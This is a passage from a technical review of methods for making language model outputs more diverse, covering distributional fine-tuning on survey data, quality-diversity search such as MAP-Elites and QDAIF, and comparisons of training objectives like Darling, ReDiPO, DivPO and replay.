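In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,229 questions from Pew Research surveys. Each prompt names a group, such as people living in the southern United States, and the loss is the forward KL divergence from that group's answer distribution to the model's. The table gives Wasserstein distances for Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA, which covers other Pew surveys, and on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs.

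| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model, prompt only | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Instruct model, prompt only | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base model, trained on the most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Base model, trained on the distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Instruct model, trained on the distribution | 0.109 | 0.148 |
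| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Without training, the instruct model did much worse than a uniform guess because it put too much probability on one option. Training on the full distribution corrected most of this, whereas training the base model on only the most common answer helped little. Training also closed over 40% of the gap to the human level for groups not in the training data, such as people over 65. The remaining error is more than three times the human figure. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance for another model, Mistral-7B, from 0.096 to about 0.07.

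*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that trained models performed reasonably well on unfamiliar countries but less well on unfamiliar questions.

Adjusting the temperature can achieve some of the improvement without retraining. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that choosing a better single temperature for a small Llama model lowered the average distance on OpinionQA from 0.22 to 0.17. Fine-tuning reached 0.13 on new questions. Temperature cannot change how the model ranks these single-letter answers, so it cannot correct a model that favours the wrong one.

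The same loss can use the spread of raters' judgements as its target. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this spread is a better training target than a majority vote when raters have real reasons to disagree. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) defines the target as the share of raters who gave each rating, and cautions that a small group may not represent the wider population. For example, if 10% of people hold a view, a panel of five will miss it 59% of the time. The target then gives that view zero probability, and the loss penalizes the model for giving it any.

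Training on the distribution of labels has had mixed results. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), it raised recall on the most disputed class from 0.608 to 0.706, although the training objective also changed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, found that it had a larger effect on which comments the model and the raters agreed on than on improving their overall agreement.

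### Open-ended prompts and instruction-following

Nobody can list the right proportions for all poems or pieces of advice, so progress on open-ended prompts depends on transfer from tasks with known targets. Baldelli and colleagues found some evidence of this transfer. They trained only on numbers, and most of their models then had higher utility on NoveltyBench. For requests such as a random city or animal, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability grew 10- to 100-fold.

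Sorensen and colleagues asked people to judge which of Gemma's answers were valid. On NoveltyBench's curated prompts, Gemma trained with Spectrum Tuning gave more distinct valid answers than either the base or the instruct model. On a second set of 100 prompts, it gave more than the instruct model but not more than the base model. Many of those prompts had specific requirements, such as answering in five words, which the model trained with Spectrum Tuning often failed to meet.

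Transfer was weaker in Jo's experiment with questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where players guess the most popular answers given by 100 people. On about 30% of questions, the original model produced none of the respondents' answers. Training reduced this share to 20% on new questions, but Jo reports that the model lost its creative abilities on other tasks.

The effect on instruction-following depends on how much the training changes the model. The short training in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions* made little difference to MTBench scores. Calibration training on numbers lowered some models' scores on other tasks, especially arithmetic. Spectrum-Tuned models scored about as well as base models on IFEval and AlpacaEval, and far below the instruct models.

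Short training answers may be part of the problem. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on brief factual answers, the median response to IFEval prompts shrank from 190 words to 20. Scores on tests that require written answers fell by 35 points on average, while scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU hardly changed. Most of the targets above also consist of short answers, so a good fit to a survey is little evidence that the model can still write longer text, such as a letter.

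The models with poor IFEval scores were tuned from base models that had never learned to follow instructions well, so the scores do not show that Spectrum Tuning destroys this ability. When Sorensen and colleagues started from instruct models, the fit to target distributions was just as good, and the number of valid answers from a description alone was slightly lower (33.4 compared with 36.7). Their instruction-following scores cover only the models tuned from base models, so it is unclear how much of their instruction-following ability the instruct models would keep.

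## Quality-diversity search in generation and training

Most of the methods described so far learn from the answers that ordinary sampling produces. Quality-diversity search deliberately looks for answers that sampling misses. It keeps a collection of good answers that differ in chosen respects and varies them to produce new candidates.

### From evolution to a map of solutions

Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, which improves a population of candidate solutions by imitating natural selection. A program copies good candidates with random changes (mutation) or combines two of them (crossover), then favours the offspring with the highest scores. Such populations tend to converge early on one or a few good solutions. An earlier remedy, Novelty Search, selects candidates that behave differently from previous ones, regardless of score. This can help when the search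 must pass through worse solutions to reach the best one, but it works poorly when solutions can differ in very many ways.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for solutions that are both good and diverse. It looks for the best solution of each kind, such as the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight.

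1. Choose a quality score and a few features, and divide the range of each feature into intervals. The combinations of intervals form a grid of cells.
2. Generate some random solutions and place each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and vary its solution.
4. Measure the quality and features of the new solution.
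5. Put it in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the occupant scores lower. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

The filled grid is called the archive. The search compares a new solution only with the one already in its cell, so a mediocre solution stays until the search finds a better one of the same kind. A new solution may belong in a different cell from its parent. Mouret and Clune cite evidence that this exchange between cells produces better solutions than a separate search for each cell. Some cells may stay empty, either because no solution has those features or because the search failed to find one.

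Suppose the features of a poem are its mood (happy or sad) and its form (rhymed or free verse), and a judge scores quality from 1 to 10.

| New poem | Varied from | Cell | Quality | Outcome | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring garden | – | Happy, rhymed | 6 | Fills the cell | 6 |
| Winter garden | Spring garden | Sad, rhymed | 5 | Fills the cell | 11 |
| Empty greenhouse | Winter garden | Sad, free verse | 7 | Fills the cell | 18 |
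| Picnic | Spring garden | Happy, rhymed | 5 | Discarded | 18 |
| Last harvest | Empty greenhouse | Sad, rhymed | 8 | Replaces "Winter garden" | 21 |

The QD score in the last column is the sum of the best quality in each cell, counting empty cells as zero. The archive ends with three poems and a score of 21 out of a possible 40. Four happy, rhymed poems of quality 9 would be better on average, but their QD score would be only 9 because they would all fall in the same cell.

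The QD score strongly rewards coverage. Adding a happy free-verse poem with a quality of 3 would raise the score as much as improving "Spring garden" from 6 to 9. The score also depends on how finely the designer divides the grid, so QD scores from different grids are not comparable.

### Language models as writer and judge

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses language models both to vary texts and to judge them, because random changes to a text mostly produce nonsense and no simple formula can tell whether a story ends tragically. The method, QDAIF, puts texts from the archive into a prompt as examples, and a 13-billion-parameter model writes a similar one. Another model then answers a yes-or-no question about the new text's quality or relevance, and the probabilities of the two answers give a quality score between 0 and 1. The answer to a similar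 question, such as whether an opinion is positive or negative, determines the text's position along a feature.

In one task, the model wrote opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based food, which the program sorted by sentiment. In the other three, it wrote stories about a spy and a politician, sorted by genre (romance to horror), by ending (happy to tragic), or by both. The grid had 20 cells when texts were sorted by one feature and 100 when they were sorted by two, and each run produced 2,000 texts. QDAIF had a higher QD score than every main baseline on all four tasks. These baselines included prompting with the same examples every time and a search that kept the 100 best texts regardless of their features.

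The human evaluation is much less decisive. Bradley et al. and some of their colleagues rated five texts per method and task. Two people rated each text without knowing which method had produced it. The table gives QD scores based on these ratings, scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Method | Opinions | Story genre | Story ending | Average | Quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same examples every time | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.767 | 4.13 |
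| Search for quality only | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| QDAIF | 0.617 | 0.767 | 0.933 | 0.772 | 3.90 |

On average, QDAIF was no better than reusing a fixed prompt. The ratings barely reflect how much of the grid each method covered, because the researchers took the five texts from different parts of the grid wherever a method had filled them. Five texts are also too few for a precise score. Just shuffling the examples in the fixed prompt lowered its average from 0.767 to 0.696.

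Bradley and colleagues used QDAIF with GPT-4 to write poems across a grid of five forms by five tones, with quality ratings up to 10. After 200 poems, QDAIF had a QD score of 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for repeatedly asking for a poem and 99 for repeatedly rewriting one seed poem. But asking GPT-4 for a poem in a randomly chosen form and tone did about as well as a version of QDAIF that also specified the form and tone. Mouret and Clune had already noted that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if one can directly produce any chosen combination of features, and an instruct model often can. The search is therefore more likely to help when a model cannot reliably produce the requested combination, or when a good result takes several rounds of revision.

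The search also requires many model calls. Each text takes one call to write, one to judge its quality and one to assess each feature. For a single prompt, a run of 2,000 texts with one feature therefore takes about 6,000 calls and leaves at most 20 texts in the archive, which is at least 300 calls per archived text. Adding features quickly makes the grid unmanageable, since five features with ten intervals each give 100,000 cells.

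Because someone must choose the features in advance, the search may miss other kinds of variety. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories left out how the two characters interacted. Adding a feature partway through can help. Runs that started with genre or ending alone and added the other halfway came close to the QD score of runs that used both from the start. The researchers suggest that a language model could propose such features, though they chose the added ones themselves.

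Errors by the judge are harder to correct because they accumulate in the archive. The judge's quality scores generally tracked human ratings, but not at the top of the scale, between 0.995 and 1. MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell, so it favours texts that the judge overrates. Suppose 100 poems belong in one cell, all with a true quality of 6, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The surviving poem will have a score of about 8.5, although it is no better than the others. A poem with a true quality of 8 and an accurate score would fail to replace it.

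A weaker judge makes this worse. When Bradley and colleagues scored the opinions by embedding similarity instead, the highest-scoring texts came to resemble the phrase that described the task. People rated the quality of these texts 1.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for texts from the same search with a language model as judge.

### Learning the features from people

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the features instead of specifying them. An evaluator looks at a reference solution, x₁, and decides which of two others resembles it more. From many such judgements, the program learns to convert each solution x into a short list of numbers z, which become its coordinates on the grid. If the evaluator considers x₂ closer than x₃, the loss is

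L = max( 0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃) ),

where D is distance and m is a margin. The loss is zero once x₃ is farther from the reference than x₂ by at least m. Early solutions are often poor, and the differences between them may not matter later, so the method collects new judgements and updates the features as the search proceeds.

Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, where the true features are the coordinates of the arm's tip. When every solution found during the search was counted, the learned features gave a QD score of 72.5 out of 100, close to the 74.8 for the true features. Features learned only once, at the start, gave 54.5. However, the solutions left in the final archive scored just 56.4, presumably because the learned grid discarded some solutions that the true grid would have kept. A program that compared the true positions made the judgements in this test.

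They also used the method to find varied images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, with a model trained on human similarity judgements replacing live evaluators. In a blind study with 50 people, 67% found these images more diverse than the highest-scoring images from ordinary sampling, and 25% found them less diverse. More people also preferred the varied set, by 58% to 32%. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes much the same idea and tests it on a standard suite of quality-diversity tasks. Neither paper applies it to text, so it is still unknown whether comparisons between stories would yield a small set of useful features.

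### Training on the archive

These methods produce an archive of varied outputs but don't change the model. After a search for poems, the model still writes new ones from the same narrow distribution. A developer could offer poems from the archive instead, but a new prompt would need a new search. Making the model's own outputs more varied requires training it on what the search found.

Bradley and colleagues tried to improve the search by fine-tuning the writing model on texts from its own archive while the search was running. The best QD score was 78.7 out of 100 with repeated fine-tuning and 84.1 without it. They suspect that the model overfitted to the archive and stopped producing texts that could improve on it.

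More recent papers apply quality-diversity search to things other than answers. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) evolves prompt embeddings, the vectors that represent a prompt inside the model. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to build an archive of varied problems for training a language model.

In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) made the most direct attempt to put an archive of answers back into a model. They trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base to write SQL queries, using 5,000 questions from Bird. Before training, they ran MAP-Elites on 1,000 of those questions. Each cell in the archive combined one of 24 general approaches, such as joining tables or nesting one query inside another, with details of the query's structure. A query had to return the correct result to enter the archive, and a shorter query replaced a longer one in the same cell.

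The search chose an approach that the archive lacked for a question, then prompted the base model to write a query using that approach, usually with an existing correct query as a starting point. If the new query was correct but used a different approach, it went into the cell for the approach it used. Ordinary sampling at the start filled 1,132 cells, and the search raised this to 2,708. The researchers kept 1,500 queries for training, about two for each question represented.

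GRPO training then added a small loss on these queries:

L = (1 − μ) L_GRPO + μ L_replay, with μ = 0.05.

L_replay is the average of −log π(y | x) / |y| over a batch of archived queries, where |y| is the length of query y. DPH-RL also replays correct answers from an earlier state of the model, but these are ordinary samples, which mostly use common approaches.

Moussa and colleagues measured variety with U@k, the expected number of different correct strategies among k samples. It adds up a pass@k calculation for each strategy s:

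U@k = Σ_s [ 1 − C(n − c_s, k) / C(n, k) ],

where c_s is the number of correct samples that use strategy s. If 10 samples include six correct queries with a join and one correct nested query, pass@5 is 1 and U@5 is 1.5. A program identifies strategies from the structure of the query, without using the approach labels from the search.

The table gives results on Bird. MaxRL is a method that gives more weight to hard questions.

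| Training | pass@128 | U@128 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the archive, then GRPO | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary samples | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 74.8% | 9.1 |

Fine-tuning on varied answers before reinforcement learning had almost no effect, because GRPO then narrowed the model as much as usual. Replay during training prevented this. Replaying ordinary correct samples from the base model accounted for 4.4 of the 6.1 additional strategies, and the search contributed the other 1.7. The search is not worth running for pass@128 alone.

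EliteReplay lost little single-attempt accuracy. It was right 52.5% of the time, at the lower end of the 52% to 56% range for the main methods, and raising μ to 0.15 reduced this to 50.3%. On Spider's unfamiliar databases, EliteReplay had the highest pass@k of any trained model at every k.

EliteReplay also kept 62% of the correct strategies that the base model had used on Bird, while the other methods kept 34% to 39%. These figures probably overstate the loss, because a strategy that the base model uses once in 128 samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in another 128. Even an unchanged model would therefore score below 100%.

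Some of this variety has little practical value, because two queries with different structures can return the same result. Ambiguous questions are a better test of useful variety. For example, a request for the average earnings of poker players might mean calculating an average from individual earnings or looking up one already stored in the database. On 500 such questions, 128 samples from EliteReplay covered both readings 27.0% of the time, compared with 4.2% for GRPO and 14.2% for the best alternative. The untrained base model covered both 37.0% of the time, so training still removed some useful variety.

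Building the archive took 72,000 generated queries. GRPO generated 102,400 during its 100 training steps, so the search added about 70% more sampling. A 30-billion-parameter model also labeled each of the 38,139 correct candidates. The experiments cover one small model and a task where a program can check every answer. For stories or advice, a fallible judge would decide what enters the archive, and replay would keep training the model on that judge's mistakes.

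### Archives of whole models

In quality-diversity reinforcement learning, each cell usually holds a complete policy, such as a neural network that makes a robot walk in a particular way. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of improving on random mutation. PGA-ME, for example, alternates random mutation with updates that follow the reward gradient. DCG-ME distils the archive into a single policy that takes the desired behaviour as an input. One model can then produce varied behaviours, but the user has to specify which one.

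Storing a policy in every cell is impractical for large language models. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so a grid of 100 would take 1.4 terabytes, before counting the cost of training them. Hedayatian and colleagues therefore drop the grid and train a small population together. Their method, RePPO, starts from the objective

S = Σ_i f_i − Σ_{i<j} √(f_i f_j) exp( −‖b_i − b_j‖² / ℓ² ),

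where f_i is the quality of policy i, b_i describes its behaviour, and ℓ sets how close two behaviours must be to count as overlapping. Two policies of quality 1 score 1 together if they behave identically, the same as one policy alone, and almost 2 if they behave very differently. In training, each policy gets the task reward plus a reward for moving away from similar policies.

Optimized as written, the objective can reward making a policy worse. If four equally good policies behave identically, making one of them slightly worse raises the total, because the penalty for overlap falls by more than the quality does. Hedayatian and colleagues found that this made training very unstable, so RePPO always gives the task reward its full weight. They applied RePPO to language models on mathematical reasoning and describe this as the first use of quality-diversity reinforcement learning to fine-tune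 language models. The policies differ from one another, but each may still give repetitive answers, so a service would have to run several models and distribute requests among them to provide variety.

In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) also built archives of language models, but used them to combine skills. They started with three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one each for coding, operating-system tasks and database tasks. Each skill has its own archive, in which the score on that skill is the quality and the scores on the other two are the features. The search moves to the next archive after every new model, so it optimizes each skill in turn.

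CycleQD creates a new model by taking a weighted average of the parameter changes that fine-tuning made in two parent models and adding it to the original model. It then randomly rescales the main components of the result, which lets the search go beyond simple mixtures of the three starting models. After 1,200 rounds, it merges the best model from each archive into one.

CycleQD's merged model averaged 52.4% across the three skills, compared with 47.0% for a model fine-tuned on all the data at once. The strongest alternative, another evolutionary merging method, reached 51.6%, so the advantage of the quality-diversity search may be small. CycleQD uses variety only to produce a more capable model. The tests measured task performance, not how many different answers the final model gives to the same prompt.

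## How much diversity is recovered, and at what cost

Diversity scores from different papers are hard to compare because the models, prompts and measures differ. The best evidence comes from studies that trained the same model with several objectives and tested every version in the same way. Two such studies used NoveltyBench. Li and colleagues tested whether diversity survives a round of training that raises quality, while Samuel and colleagues tried to recover diversity that earlier training had removed.

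### Keeping diversity while quality rises

Li and colleagues compared Darling with ordinary GRPO, the unlikeliness reward and DivPO, training one model per method on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the results in the table, GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval answers. Ratings on EQ-Bench, a creative writing test, are based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgements.

| Llama model and training | distinct₁₀ | AlpacaEval 2.0 | EQ-Bench rating |
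|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none (instruct model) | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| 8B, GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| 8B, DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 |
| 8B, unlikeliness reward | 3.53 | 45.6% | 724 |
| 8B, Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| 70B, none (instruct model) | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| 70B, GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1,261 |
| 70B, unlikeliness reward | 3.15 | 69.5% | 1,346 |
| 70B, Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1,531 |

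GRPO reduced the 8B model's distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08. The unlikeliness reward prevented 45% of that loss, DivPO prevented 71%, and Darling prevented all of it, finishing only 0.21 above the starting score. On the 70B model, which started with less diversity, Darling added 1.31 distinct answers.

On the 8B model, DivPO scored 5.2 points lower than GRPO on AlpacaEval, and the unlikeliness reward scored 3.1 points lower. DivPO's lower win rate may come from its use of the DPO loss rather than its choice of pairs. Darling scored 6.5 points higher than GRPO, partly because it omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

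Darling's only apparent loss of quality was on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, where it scored slightly below GRPO, but the difference is within the margin of error. The two other versions with a diversity reward also scored below GRPO there (32.7% and 31.3%, against 33.9%), which makes a small real loss more plausible. All four scored far above the starting model's 6.4%.

### Recovering earlier losses

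Samuel and colleagues applied DPO, DivPO and ReDiPO to three finished instruct models, using prompts from Dolly and the same number of training steps for each method. The two Qwen rows marked "stories" come from a separate comparison on 5,500 story prompts from DDPO's training data. GPT-5.4 mini judged MTBench and Arena-Hard. Lower HarmBench scores are better.

| Model and training | distinct₁₀ | MTBench | IFEval | HarmBench | Arena-Hard |
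|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 8.78 | 5.48 | 0.349 | 0.413 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 2.56 | 7.45 | 0.817 | 0.042 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-4B, DPO | 2.56 | 7.11 | 0.813 | 0.063 | 0.282 |
| Qwen3-4B, DivPO | 2.57 | 7.28 | 0.832 | 0.050 | 0.282 |
| Qwen3-4B, ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.04 | 0.812 | 0.029 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-4B, DDPO, stories | 6.83 | 5.29 | 0.566 | 0.296 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-4B, ReDiPO, stories | 5.88 | 7.38 | 0.817 | 0.075 | 0.287 |
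| Olmo-3-7B, base | 8.17 | 5.01 | 0.229 | 0.554 | 0.146 |
| Olmo-3-7B, instruct | 5.57 | 6.92 | 0.823 | 0.104 | 0.140 |
| Olmo-3-7B, DPO | 5.17 | 6.70 | 0.819 | 0.092 | 0.140 |
| Olmo-3-7B, DivPO | 5.23 | 7.06 | 0.828 | 0.092 | 0.128 |
| Olmo-3-7B, ReDiPO | 7.43 | 6.96 | 0.843 | 0.083 | 0.140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 8.79 | 4.38 | 0.089 | 0.525 | 0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 5.16 | 6.48 | 0.743 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
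| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 3.67 | 6.46 | 0.645 | 0.367 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DivPO | 4.97 | 6.08 | 0.604 | 0.250 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReDiPO | 7.42 | 6.59 | 0.684 | 0.192 | 0.186 |

ReDiPO closed 55% of the diversity gap between the base and instruct models for Qwen, 72% for Olmo and 62% for Llama. The paper reports gains over the instruct models of 134%, 33% and 44%. Qwen's is the largest because its instruct model started so low. Closing the whole gap would not necessarily be desirable, because distinct₁₀ also counts bad answers, and Llama's base model met all the requirements of an IFEval prompt only 8.9% of the time.

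Each row comes from a single training run. The 95% intervals, between 0.3 and 0.6 on distinct₁₀, cover only the variation across test prompts, so a second run could differ by more. ReDiPO's gains in diversity are well outside these intervals, but most of the differences on the other tests are not. The choice of checkpoint also favoured diversity. From each run, Samuel and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the most varied answers to 100 validation prompts, as long as its average reward was at most 6 below the instruct model's and its share of safe answers was at most 15 percentage points lower. These limits are loose, and stricter ones might have kept more quality and less diversity.

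Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured nearly the same diversity before training (5.28 and 5.16). ReDiPO raised it to 7.42 and Darling to 5.49. But the comparison also depends on quality, since Darling raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 23 points, while ReDiPO left Arena-Hard roughly unchanged. ReDiPO is the more natural choice for a model whose quality is already good enough, and Darling for one that still needs reinforcement learning.

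### Why DivPO did so little

DivPO did not raise diversity on any of the three instruct models in the second study, although Lanchantin and colleagues had reported large gains. Part of the conflict arises because most of DivPO's published gains are relative to DPO, which often reduces a model's diversity. On Llama, DPO lowered distinct₁₀ to 3.67 while DivPO kept it at 4.97, a larger difference than the intervals can explain. On Qwen and Olmo, DPO changed diversity very little, so DivPO had little loss to prevent.

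The tasks also differ. In the experiment with invented people, Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested the model on a single prompt. In the keyword experiment, the test titles were new, but the task was always to produce five words. NoveltyBench contains many unrelated requests, so the model would have to learn to vary its answers in general.

The measure of rarity is probably a third reason. Samuel and colleagues selected DivPO's pairs by average log-probability per token, which can favour odd wording as much as new ideas. That works well when the test counts different words, as the keyword test did, but distinct₁₀ doesn't count a rewording of the same answer as a different one. Offline training is a less convincing explanation, because DivPO's offline version did almost as well as its online one at inventing people when it used a probability-based measure of rarity.

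The result from Li and colleagues fits this reading. DivPO again left the model less diverse than it started, but much more diverse than ordinary training did. Three of DivPO's authors also worked on that study, so a careless implementation seems unlikely. DivPO seems able to slow the loss of diversity in a general instruct model, but the evidence that it can reverse that loss comes mostly from much narrower tasks.

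### Instruction-following, safety and compute

ReDiPO's clearest loss was on Llama, where the IFEval score fell from 0.743 to 0.684, or about 30 more failures per 500 prompts, though the intervals overlap. Ordinary DPO fell further, to 0.645, and DivPO to 0.604, so the cause may be additional DPO training on these prompts rather than the attempt to increase diversity. On Qwen, ReDiPO lost 0.41 points on MTBench, compared with 0.34 for DPO.

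ReDiPO had the lowest HarmBench score on all three models when it trained on the Dolly prompts. The HarmBench scores are all close to multiples of 1/240, which suggests that the test has 240 harmful requests. If so, Qwen went from fulfilling 10 to 7, Olmo from 25 to 20, and Llama from 54 to 46. None of these drops is large enough to be convincing on its own. After ReDiPO, Llama fulfilled 7 requests that the instruct model had refused, so it must have refused about 15 that the instruct model had fulfilled. After ordinary DPO, it fulfilled 40 that the instruct model had refused.

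These tests used only direct harmful requests, without jailbreaks or misleading context. The improvement also depended on the training prompts. After ReDiPO training on story prompts, Qwen's score rose to 0.075, or 18 requests, although that change is again within the intervals.

On Qwen, DDPO gave more distinct answers than ReDiPO but degraded the model much more. Its HarmBench score rose from the instruct model's 0.042 to 0.296, or from about 10 fulfilled harmful requests to 71. Its MTBench and Arena-Hard scores were almost the same as the base model's, so DDPO seems to have undone much of the training that made the model an assistant.

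The weighted loss may not have caused this damage. DDPO trained on stories written by people, while ReDiPO used the same prompts with answers in the instruct model's own style. Training with ordinary DPO on the human stories would show how much damage the data does without the weights. Until someone runs that test, it would be unwise to apply DDPO to a general assistant based on its results for fiction.

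ReDiPO needs little computing power by the standards of post-training. No training run took more than about 5 hours on a single GPU, and the whole study took 250 to 300 GPU-hours. Samuel and colleagues reduced the computation by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They note that results could differ with full training or with models larger than 8 billion parameters. To prepare the data for each model, they also had to generate and filter about 176,000 responses and rewrite half of them.

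Darling generates eight new responses per prompt during training, so one pass through its 10,000 prompts requires 80,000 responses. The classifier has 28 pairs to compare in each group of eight, although grouping similar responses during the comparisons can reduce that number. Neither method adds computation after training.

### Temperature, prompts and more samples

Changes at generation time require no retraining. Li and colleagues sampled their models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and plotted reward against the number of distinct answers. Darling had a better tradeoff between quality and diversity than GRPO or the starting model at both model sizes, so raising the temperature within that range did not make up for the diversity GRPO had lost. Slocum and colleagues found something similar for Soft Preference Learning, though filtering out improbable tokens narrowed its advantage.

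More recent models respond to temperature in very different ways. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) introduce ModeBench, a set of problems that each have many correct solutions. Its five domains are graph colouring, Countdown, short Python programs, algebra, and choosing ingredients for a snack. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it gives, so a reworded answer does not count as a new one.

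With explicit reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol produced an average of 0.67 different correct solutions in eight attempts at temperature 0 and 1.15 at temperature 2, while its accuracy per attempt fell from 62.1% to 55.9%. For Grok 4.3, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 made no clear difference to the number of solutions and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The same change cut Kimi K3's accuracy from 96.6% to 21.3%, because most of its answers reached the token limit.

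Asking for variety in the prompt takes almost no effort. The three system prompts that Samuel and colleagues tried achieved, on average, 35% of ReDiPO's diversity gain on Qwen, 41% on Olmo and 2% on Llama. A developer could get more by choosing the best of the three, but the comparison does not show how the prompts affected answer quality. It also leaves out verbalized sampling, a 2025 method that prompts a model for a distribution of answers instead of a single one. That method would be a more demanding baseline than a general request for originality.

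A service could also draw more samples and discard the repeats. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* argues, however, that methods applied at generation time cannot recover answers missing from the model's distribution. In practice, very rare answers are also out of reach. When d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, they found between 1.7 and 2.6 different graph colourings on average, depending on the difficulty level. On the Python problems, which have hundreds of known solutions, they found between 1.3 and 3.8.

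Some of this repetition comes from the benchmark's wording. Removing hints about the method from the algebra prompts led GPT-5.6 Sol to give almost one more distinct solution per eight correct answers. Combining two models can also help. For all 21 pairs of seven commercial and open models, four answers from each model gave more distinct solutions than the average for eight answers from a single model in the pair, but only ten pairs gave more than the more diverse model did alone.

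### A stronger KL penalty

Raising β, which strengthens the KL penalty, is the simplest change to training. Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made summaries less diverse, but two later studies found the opposite. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analysed a simple model that finds paths through a graph. Without a penalty, its answers kept getting less varied even after it solved every training problem. A KL penalty preserved diversity but sometimes reduced accuracy. Their experiments used a single-layer transformer, so the result is more useful for explaining the effect than for choosing settings.

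d'Aliberti and colleagues tested six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.3, on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They measured diversity as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. Unlike pass@k, this doesn't rise just because the model is right more often. On the snack problems, β = 0.3 gave a diversity of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 0.83, better than any replay result they give for comparison. The starting model was already very varied there, at 0.91, so staying close to it was enough. On algebra, the same β gave a diversity of only 0.10, and pass@8 was 0.21, against 0.82 with replay. A KL penalty is therefore a serious competitor when the reference model is both varied and fairly accurate, and a poor one when the model still has a lot to learn.

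### Replaying solutions found earlier

The replay method in that study, like EliteReplay, trains the model on stored correct answers, but it needs no separate search. Whenever the model produces a new correct solution during training, the method stores one example of it, keeping up to 16 solutions per problem. Each update then adds the same kind of loss as EliteReplay, averaged over the stored solutions to one problem. Every stored solution counts equally, however often the model has produced it. The loss therefore still trains the model toward solutions that have become rare in its own samples, which ordinary reinforcement learning would not do.

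d'Aliberti and colleagues added this loss to Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. They also tried giving the ordinary method 50% more samples, either by training for longer or by using larger groups. The table gives averages over the five domains for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Two of the scores are ranges because they differ slightly between the paper's comparisons.

| Training | pass@8 | Diversity of correct answers |
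|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| Dr. GRPO, 12 passes instead of 8 | 0.43 | 0.013 |
| Dr. GRPO, groups of 24 instead of 16 | 0.44 | 0.008 |
| Replay of the first solution found | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Replay of every solution found | 0.75–0.80 | 0.37–0.38 |

Replay added only 2.4% to the training time, so extra sampling is a worse use of compute here. More than half of the gain in diversity came from replaying a single solution per problem, so practising several solutions to the same problem cannot explain that part of the gain. Replay may simply have stopped training from breaking down.

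The baseline, Dr. GRPO, trained poorly on some tasks. In the Python domain, 98.5% of its groups gave no training signal because the answers were all correct or all wrong, and the model came to repeat one answer to each problem. Tuning the baseline helped on most tasks, but it remained far behind replay on the two tasks for which d'Aliberti and colleagues report a full comparison. Replay's advantage was also smaller on larger models. On Qwen2.5-3B, it raised diversity by 0.13 over Dr. GRPO and by 0.09 over MaxRL, which gives more weight to hard problems.

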